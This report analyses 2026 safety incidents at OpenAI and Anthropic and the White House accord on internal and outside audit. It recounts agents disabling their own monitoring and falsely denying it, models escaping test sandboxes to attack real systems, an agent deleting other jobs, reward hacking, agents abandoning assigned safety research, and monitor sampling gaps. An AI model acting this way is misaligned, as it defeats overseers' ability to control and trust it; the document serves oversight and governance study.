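The quarantine was one of several restrictions, each with its own conditions for ending:

| What OpenAI stopped | Condition for resuming | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that could run code or use internet tools in research, immediately after the incident | Each project had to meet new rules on isolation, network access and monitoring | OpenAI brought projects back one by one, and many involving Astra were still paused on 18 August |
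| The research model and its derivatives, by 25 July | Case-by-case approval, with limits on where and how the model runs | The model was still in restricted storage when OpenAI reported on 26 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Stronger defences and wider monitoring | The pause lasted two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs had to test the safeguards and provide more evidence that the model was aligned | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
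| Training of the most advanced models, from late September | OpenAI had to strengthen the isolation of its training systems | Training resumed in October without internet access |

OpenAI has not named anyone who ordered these measures, though its Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to company leadership. On 21 July it said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new restrictions. A week later it said it would take its findings to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group after completing its review. This suggests that management imposed the first restrictions and informed the board, with formal review to follow. That order makes sense in an emergency, but it does not show whether the committee could have secured a pause if management had opposed one.

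There is no sign that a government ordered the pauses. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI could therefore decide for itself when it had met its conditions. Those for the largest run were also rather vague, since an outsider could not tell from "more evidence of alignment" which tests the model had to pass, how well it had to do, or who would judge the results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step, but that pacing needed to be predictable and verifiable.

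An incident in September made his criticism look stronger. About a month after OpenAI restarted the largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model had connected to another company's chatbot. This was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but the stricter security introduced in August had not kept the model off the internet.

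OpenAI then used its own agents to look for weaknesses. After the July incident, it had kept a few connections open for measurement, logging and identity checks. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them a limited route to the internet, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg and OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI repaired the flaws, told its suppliers about them and tightened its network restrictions. It announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, that it was moving frontier model training offline.

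The new condition is simpler than the earlier ones. OpenAI will keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards good enough to prevent unauthorised actions there. OpenAI still judges the safeguards itself, but an outside auditor could check whether training systems are connected to the internet much more easily than whether a model is sufficiently aligned.

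The second pause is also better evidence than the first that OpenAI will use its power to intervene. In July it acted after a major attack that another company had already made public, but in September it stopped expensive training over a smaller incident. It had learned to treat a minor escape as a warning, which its staff had failed to do in May and June.

### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitors

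By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The Hugging Face incident was the worst in this longer series. Publishing so many cases is unusually open, but the public often heard about them only after several months.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the breach happened in June but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

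Slow monitoring or slow notification could have caused the delay. OpenAI may have discovered the breach only when it went back through old records, as it did with large amounts of agent activity after July, or it may have known earlier and waited to report it. To tell which, an investigator would need three dates: when the breach happened, when an OpenAI employee first recognised it, and when OpenAI told the Australian government.

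The prime minister's two judgements are compatible. A government that runs a health data system needs to know about a breach before anyone can be sure it was minor, so that it can check what the intruder saw and fix the vulnerability. It cannot do this if only the company that caused the breach knows about it.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure procedure, introduced in September, might not prevent another delay. The procedure allows extra time for complex cases, which would probably include a breach of a foreign government's website. Its deadlines also apply to public disclosure rather than to notifying the affected organisation, which needs to hear first. OpenAI could set itself a short deadline for privately warning the victim and still publish complex cases later.

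On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that on two recent occasions its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this might be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

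A monitor cannot reliably supervise an agent that can change the monitor's settings, whether the agent is deceptive or just overeager. OpenAI had already warned in its August report that companies should expect models to attack the systems that control them. Separate permissions and an alarm that goes off when monitoring stops would reduce the risk. The false denial is also a reason not to rely on an agent's account of its actions. Staff need to check that account against records the agent cannot edit.

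OpenAI disclosed these two cases soon after they happened, although it had no explanation for them. Early disclosure is more useful to other developers than a complete account several months later, because they may give their own agents similar permissions.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, during the second training pause, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

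OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

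The two accounts overlap. If Korbak's description is accurate, OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR rather than to the communication itself. A company can reasonably restrict what employees send to outsiders, especially material that might reveal how to build a powerful model or break into the company's systems. METR accepted restrictions on what it could publish about Hugging Face. But a company can also use a rule about how employees communicate as a pretext for punishing them for what they said. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here without seeing the messages and the policies.

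During its inquiry, METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had put together the data. METR praised their openness. Formal access would have been much less useful if the researchers had answered only the exact questions they were asked, or had consulted a lawyer before pointing out that something was missing.

The dismissals could also discourage warnings inside the company. OpenAI now wants staff to report weak and ambiguous signals early, but an employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about safety information may wait for proof. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because other employees have to judge the risk from what they can see. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that fear kept the team that saw the message board in May from telling senior leaders. The team may not have realised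 how important it was.

California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which gives the company another reason to control what its staff write and say about incidents. OpenAI could protect its secrets and still reassure employees by publishing clear rules on what they may tell an outside evaluator. It could also let the board's safety committee review any dismissal involving such contact, so that managers do not have the final say on firing an employee who criticised their decisions.

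## Anthropic's monitoring gap and testing incidents of 2026

In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its safeguards had failed without producing any warnings, because the setting that turned it off also turned off its alarm. It also disclosed several other failures in its monitoring. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff saw warnings about their agents but misjudged them.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

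Anthropic gives outside contractors access to its models to get feedback on their answers. In May 2025, it began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reported. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

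When a classifier detects a dangerous request, it should block the answer and log a flag for reviewers. Anthropic had a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. A dangerous request from a contractor would have gone through without a flag, so reviewers would have seen no flags whether or not all 50,000 people had behaved well. The raw conversations still existed, but nobody had a reason to search them.

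The contractors' employers had vetted them, but many of those firms could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic technical training. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of these firms, for example in red-teaming (deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model). Dangerous questions from a red-teamer would have looked like normal work.

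In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Neither The Next Web nor a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), explains how staff found the faulty classifier setting, so it is unclear whether the tip led them to it.

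Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found a few whose content could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

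This is fairly reassuring, though that depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag would help to estimate this. Anthropic also argued that most conversations were short, while real help with a weapon would take repeated work over weeks. But the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges with the models, so many people could have returned to the same subject many times.

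Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February, while the classifiers were off. It rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time classifiers among its main protections. In August it raised the February rating to "low". It also said the discovery made other, similar problems seem more likely.

### Honest reporting and poor detection

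The disclosure can be read as a sign that Anthropic's system works. thezvi was grateful for the report, thought Anthropic had revealed much that it did not have to, and would have expected mistakes at least as bad. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. A forgotten setting is an ordinary mistake that other companies could easily have made.

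The other reading is that a system that misses such a gap for eleven months does not work. The February report went through Anthropic's internal criticism and approval, but it did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Reviewers are much less likely to notice a system that nobody has mentioned than a weak point in an argument.

Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence of its honesty, but the eleven months are strong evidence that its early-warning monitoring failed, and that failure matters more for preventing harm. If a contractor had used a model to work on a weapon in 2025, an honest report in August 2026 would have come too late to stop the work.

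*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August disclosures, recommends two fairly simple remedies: keeping the logs running when blocking is off, and regularly sending each safeguard requests that it should catch. Sending such requests daily on the contractors' platforms would have exposed the gap almost immediately.

### How much the internal monitors read

Anthropic also said that it monitors its own agents by having two models review samples of internal activity afterward. Claude Opus 4.6 sees only what an agent produced, while Claude Opus 4.8 also sees the instructions the agent received.

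| Internal activity | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Actions with a potentially important effect in the most common coding software | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently |

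Opus 4.8 also reads whatever Opus 4.6 flags. A low sampling rate can still catch behaviour that an agent repeats. If a monitor reads a random 0.2% of actions, it has about an 86% chance of reading at least one of 1,000 harmful ones. But if the agent takes only one harmful action, the monitor has only a 1 in 500 chance of reading it, and one action may be enough to delete important data.

According to thezvi, the automated filter that selects which flags people read reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around the system and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The monitors do not cover some forms of internal use, and Anthropic admitted that there are simple ways to disable monitoring. Its models did not name these weaknesses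 when staff asked them to guess the most important ones.

In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents without the usual permission checks. Staff found out when one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks it meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have stopped the first agent from skipping the permission checks, but its monitors still do not cover all use of these computers.

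In another case, several agents doing safety research shared a notebook. They were looking for training data that seemed harmless but would make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about this and decided only to refine existing methods, and others did the same after reading its note. The agents had recorded what they were doing in the notebook, but staff were watching the automatic scores, which still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed slow progress and read the notebook.

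A training error may also have made the monitors less reliable. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish models for their written reasoning, because that could teach them to hide their intentions, but the reasoning repeatedly reached the automatic graders by mistake. In affected training batches, the rate was 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% to 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was noticeably better at concealing forbidden behaviour in tests where monitors had access to its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* welcomed the disclosure but said this kind of error significantly reduces confidence that a model's written reasoning will reveal an intention to misbehave.

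### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests as the reason, not the deleted jobs or the notebook. It thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

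The rating is cautious, but it suggests that Anthropic does not fully trust its own argument. The company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the draft. Claude found that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. It called the section largely faithful to the evidence but said that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely removed an important incident from the public version when it could have described it in general terms. Anthropic published the report anyway, though it called the criticisms fair and said it would have liked more time to address some of them.

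Claude had an obvious conflict of interest in reviewing Anthropic's case for trusting Claude, and it said so. The review took 24 minutes. It was still useful because readers learned about a disagreement they could not have seen from the rating alone.

thezvi would have been inclined to rate the risk "medium". Part of Anthropic's argument was that its monitoring would have revealed widespread misbehaviour. Yet for months the company had failed to notice that its models were attacking real websites during tests.

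### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic began checking its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Casar (2026), a member of Congress who questioned the company. Staff searched about 141,000 transcripts. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

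The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran with safeguards switched off.

The first search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found no further incidents as serious as these four.

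The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given models internet access and run one exercise 122 times. In ten runs, models took unauthorised action against real targets. According to ai.rud.is, there were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

At first, Anthropic treated the three incidents in its own tests mainly as operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that they believed it. It later withdrew that conclusion. When researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and were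 willing to risk harm to complete the task.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Network records showing that the model had reached the internet could have let them check that claim.

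### What Anthropic paused and what had to change

Fortune reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's 31 August announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause that affected cybersecurity tests and the riskier settings in which unreleased models learn by reinforcement learning.

| What Anthropic paused | What it changed | Status on 31 August |
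|---|---|---|
| Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Partners had to accept rules on isolation, permitted targets and live monitoring | Running again |
| Its own cybersecurity tests | A classifier now blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. High-risk tests moved to stronger isolation | Running again after a brief pause |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Anthropic added a similar classifier, designed not to teach models to evade it | Mostly running again, with some settings awaiting manual review or a better classifier |

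The rules for partners address the causes of the incidents. By default, a test must have no internet access, and the partner must check this before every evaluation. Before starting, the partner should also have the model try to escape under close supervision. The partner should make sure the task is solvable, because models often look for other routes when a task is impossible, as OpenAI's agents did. The instructions must state which targets the model may attack, and a live monitor must stop any run that goes beyond them.

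Anthropic also admitted that its security work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work among the new measures. Anthropic said the transfer was part of an effort that began in April, before it knew about any of the incidents.

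Anthropic did not name the person who ordered the pauses. It carried out the first review itself and later signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms give METR much more freedom than OpenAI's agreement gave its investigators, who were limited to seven questions.

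Two earlier interventions show that Anthropic can act well before a public incident. In February, staff saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. They returned the model to an earlier version, discarding three days of training, and changed the training tasks before continuing. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and put those back only after repairs.

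These are good examples of early warning followed by action. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate flags as false alarms, which let faulty tasks stay in training longer. More sensitive monitors would not have helped in those cases, because the reviewers had already received the warnings.

### What Congress asked

On 10 August, a group of members of Congress led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Anthropic asking for the logs of the incidents and details of how the incidents had happened. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient and said the company had not fully answered most of the questions.

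Anthropic told Casar that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. It also said that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented all three. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

His most important unanswered question was how often, over the past year, an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether Anthropic had told anyone. He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. The answers would help establish whether there were no warning signs or staff had ignored them, which cannot be determined from the number of incidents alone. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

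Anthropic's later assessment answered some of his points. He had asked whether the company could confirm that there were only three incidents. It could not safely have done so in August, because it later found a fourth. Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and the results of its experiments, and reported that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three original incidents. Its search of 481 million transcripts for internet access partly addressed his question about internal models, but a model can exceed its authority without going online.

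### Was the Mythos Preview analysis late?

Another dispute concerns how quickly Anthropic told the public about a new model. It began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The February Risk Report treated an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the company's most capable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published a risk analysis of it on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

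*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a blog post, argues that this probably broke the policy. The policy required an analysis of a significantly more capable model once Anthropic deployed it "publicly". In its April announcement, the company said partners such as large technology firms had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. If their access counted as public deployment, the analysis was late.

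The policy did not define public deployment. One commenter, who does not work at Anthropic, thought the term naturally meant a release that ordinary people could use, and Mythos Preview had not had one even by 7 April. But Anthropic cited the rule about released models when it explained why it was publishing the analysis. The blog post's author therefore argued that Anthropic seemed to count access for selected organisations as public deployment, and saw no principled reason to include the organisations that joined in April but not the earlier partners.

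The second charge, which concerns the 30-day rule for internal models, is weaker because the 30 days began only when Anthropic *determined* that a model posed significant extra risks. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not have been a significant increase. Even if it was, the analysis was on time if Anthropic reached that conclusion no earlier than about 8 March. When the author consulted Claude, its answer was that there was a strong case that Anthropic should have published sooner, but that the matter was unclear.

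Anthropic is not known to have published an answer to either charge. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before expanding its use as an internal agent. The dispute is therefore about when outsiders learned of the risks. A delay of several weeks could matter to partners who gave the model access to their own systems, because they had to decide on precautions without the published analysis.

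In May, Anthropic refined its rules on risk updates for individual models in version 3.3 of the policy. If the deadline began when a model was first used internally, instead of when the company reached a conclusion about the model's risks, outsiders could check it more easily and staff would have no reason to delay that conclusion.

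## The White House accord and the case for internal audit

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of disclosures about agents breaking out of tests, six AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) promised to check their own safety controls and to let outsiders check them too. Microsoft did not sign. The document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

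The second of the accord's four layers looks a lot like internal audit, which many developers seem to lack for AI safety. But the companies did not promise to make this internal team independent of management, and without that independence it may not tell directors what executives would prefer to keep quiet.

### What the companies signed

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

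| Layer | What the company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways | How serious a danger must be before the company acts |
| Internal team | Check that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems found | Whether the team answers to the executives whose work it checks |
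| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, how much access they get and whether they can publish |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee oversee the work, hear from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed | Whether the committee has its own staff or can stop a release |

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that the public never sees, such as OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face attack.

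The fourth layer is probably the most valuable, because executives have less control over what the board knows if directors hear from auditors as well as managers. But none of the four layers gives a particular person or body intervention authority. A company could find a dangerous fault, report it to everyone on the list and keep the model running while it worked on a repair.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but for now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

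### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place.) The White House then published the dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

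| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and examine whether it is keeping its promises |

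These deadlines are mostly for starting work. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The roadmap only has to exist by the end of the year, and the board meeting is only an aim. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

The order of these steps is also awkward, because an auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard, but the companies can hire their auditors a month before setting the minimum standards. An auditor who starts work on 31 December will also have little to report to a board committee that meets in January. The first compliance review will therefore probably rely on what managers tell the directors, unless a company already has audit work to draw on.

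A change in how the internal team's job is described could matter more in the long run. In September, its job was to check that monitoring worked. In December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said both the team and the outside auditor were there to "monitor model safety". If the new team runs the monitors, somebody else has to check that they work, and a company could meet the December deadline without appointing anyone to do so. The change may just be loose drafting in a short statement. The companies could settle the question by publishing the team's duties.

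### Which parts the companies already have

In the Three Lines Model, the accord's first layer belongs mainly to the first line, the engineers whose work creates the risk. The accord's second layer could be internal audit (the third line) or another compliance team (the second line), depending on whom it reports to. The outside auditor and the board committee sit outside the three lines.

Existing bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do some of this work:

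| Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors for agents, and staff who can end an experiment | Classifiers and monitors for internal agents | Early warning evaluations and response plans |
| Internal team | The Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence, but management appoints it | Staff criticise draft Risk Reports, and the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance | The Launch Review forum approves releases |
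| Outside audit | METR's limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | METR's reviews, and a roughly yearly check of procedures | Outside testers examine some models |
| Board oversight | The Safety and Security Committee | The full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet directors, but it also includes managers and only advises |

OpenAI is closest to qualifying on board oversight. Anthropic's trust is independent of management but is not a board committee, so Anthropic may need to create or designate one. Google's council would not qualify in its present form if "independent" means free of executives.

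The second row is the weakest for all three companies. The Safety Advisory Group, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Launch Review forum all help decide what happens to a model, so none of them can independently check the decisions it took part in. Listed companies such as Alphabet usually have internal auditors, who traditionally focus on financial records and legal compliance. Extending their work to AI safety might be easier than creating a new department, if the auditors can hire people who understand the models.

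### What internal auditors would add

Schuett's paper on internal audit, which first appeared in 2023, begins with several reasons why frontier AI is hard to govern. Dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably and go unnoticed. Developers may struggle to stop a deployed model from causing harm, models can spread quickly, and methods for assessing the risks are immature. Schuett also thought developers did not seem to follow established risk management practice. Internal auditors can find out whether the company's precautions work and tell the board, though they cannot make a model's abilities more predictable.

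The board needs internal audit because directors cannot inspect the systems themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on biological classifiers, and no one involved knew that the classifiers were off for contractors. An honest report from management can still mislead a board if the managers are wrong. Internal auditors would have had a reason to test the claim about the classifiers before the directors relied on it.

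To do this, auditors must be able to give managers bad news without risking their jobs. The head of internal audit usually reports to the board, typically to its audit committee, and deals with the chief executive only on everyday administration. The board approves the audit plan and budget and has the final say on hiring or firing the head. Under the profession's standards, auditors are also presumed not to be objective about work they were responsible for in the past year. This rule would be especially restrictive for an AI company, since the people best able to audit its safeguards may be the engineers who built them.

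Gomez and colleagues' December 2025 memo applies this general case to specific design choices, including who does the audits. A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two, which auditors call co-sourcing. Employees get to know the company's systems and can follow a problem for months. Outside specialists bring skills that the company cannot easily hire, but they need time to understand its systems, and each extra person with access to model weights or security plans increases the risk of a leak.

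Combining a small permanent team with outside specialists seems the most sensible approach for frontier AI. The team could keep track of the systems and choose what to examine, then bring in, say, a biologist to judge tests for bioweapons risk or a security expert to look for ways around a sandbox. It could show them sensitive material on the company's premises without giving them copies.

Gomez and colleagues also consider how often audits should happen. A yearly audit suits rules that rarely change, such as who can overrule a release decision, but is poorly suited to model safeguards. The contractors' classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026, so annual audits could have passed them in April 2025 and not found the problem until April 2026. Quarterly checks would have limited the gap to about three months. Auditors could also run checks after events such as a new model, a new type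 of customer or a serious near miss.

### Auditing a classifier on every channel

Suppose a company tells its board that a classifier blocks dangerous biology requests on all its models. The internal auditors want to know whether it does so on every model.

1. **Find every channel.** The auditors begin with records that the safety team does not control, such as bills, access keys and network traffic. From these they list every route to a model, including the public app, business customers, contractors, outside testers and staff. They compare this with the safety team's own list. Any route that appears only in the auditors' list needs an explanation.
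2. **Read the settings.** For each route, they check whether the classifier is on. If somebody has turned it off, they look for the name of the person who approved the exception, the reason and the date when it ends.
3. **Compare two totals.** They count the exchanges on each route and the number of times the classifier ran. The totals should roughly match.
4. **Send test requests.** They send harmless requests that engineers have designed to trigger the classifier. They check that it blocks each one and that the flag reaches a reviewer.
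5. **Report and retest.** They rate how serious each fault is, agree on an owner and a date for the repair, and test again afterwards. Serious faults go to the board committee straight away.

The third step would probably have been enough at Anthropic. The contractors generated roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and the classifiers ran on none of them. Counting flags alone would not have revealed this.

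The first step matters most for channels that nobody has thought about. Random sampling can be a poor method here. If a company has 200 routes and one lacks a classifier, auditors who examine 20 at random have only a 10% chance of finding it. Checking the settings and totals on every route is better, and a computer can do most of it. The auditors can then spend their time on exceptions and on routes missing from the list.

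Engineers should still send test requests every day, since they are responsible for keeping the classifier running. The auditors' job is to make sure the daily tests happen and cover every route, and that somebody reads the results. If auditors ran the tests themselves, they would become part of the control and could not judge it independently.

Auditors should also ask why the fault persisted. If an auditor had only switched Anthropic's classifiers back on, another employee could still have misused the setting that disabled them.

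### Working with outside auditors

Internal auditors know the company better than outside auditors do, but they can be less independent because the company pays their salaries. Outside auditors often see only what the company chooses to show them, as METR found when it noticed gaps in OpenAI's data.

Schuett recommends coordinating the two through an approach called combined assurance. In its simplest form, the board committee keeps a list of the main risks and who has checked each safeguard. The list shows where two groups are repeating each other's work and, more usefully, which safeguards nobody has checked. In the classifier example, outside auditors would not need to repeat all 200 checks. They could test ten routes to see whether the internal results were reliable, then search for routes that the internal auditors had missed.

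Outside review works only if the reviewers are willing to disagree. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the companies have left the most important questions about these reviewers unanswered: who is qualified, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep its promise with a searching examination and another with a brief look at a few safe topics. Readers should be suspicious when a firm approves controls it helped to design. They could also mistake a favourable report on a narrow subject for approval of the whole company.

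The energy company Enron is the usual warning. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, also did internal audit and consulting work for it. Andersen was partly checking its own work and risked losing a very large client if it objected. In 2002, Congress barred external auditors from doing internal audit for the listed companies they audit, and made those companies' board audit committees responsible for hiring and paying the external auditors.

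AI developers could adopt these rules before any law requires them to. Desai adds that auditors should disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and accept an independent review of their quality. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of this kind, so stricter entry requirements could help her business. Her argument is still good, and the companies could meet most of these conditions by publishing a few pages about the contract.

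Even a nonprofit evaluator that charges nothing can feel pressure if it depends on a developer's permission, as METR acknowledged after its OpenAI inquiry. Both nonprofit evaluators and paid auditors would benefit from a long contract with the board committee that managers could not cancel over a finding they disliked.

No single profession has all the necessary skills. People who test models know how to look for dangerous abilities, while accountants and security assessors know how to trace a decision through a company's records. Desai cites a new joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with technical tests that assessors repeat each quarter. This approach is useful for products that businesses buy, but it would need much more work before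 it could cover a dangerous model still in training.

### Limits and objections

Schuett concedes that internal audit would add friction. Engineers have to stop building or repairing things to answer questions and find records, and a developer that releases models every few weeks will notice the lost time. But auditors do not need to approve every release, and they should not, because approval would give them a stake in the decision. They can concentrate on parts of the system that many models share, such as logging, access and classifiers. A month of auditing is also little work compared with searching millions of old conversations after a safeguard has failed.

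Capture by management is harder to prevent. Executives can befriend auditors, delay their requests or offer them better jobs elsewhere in the company. Reporting directly to the board helps, though less if the directors are reluctant to confront the chief executive. Auditors cannot make a weak board act, but giving it a written finding makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know about a problem.

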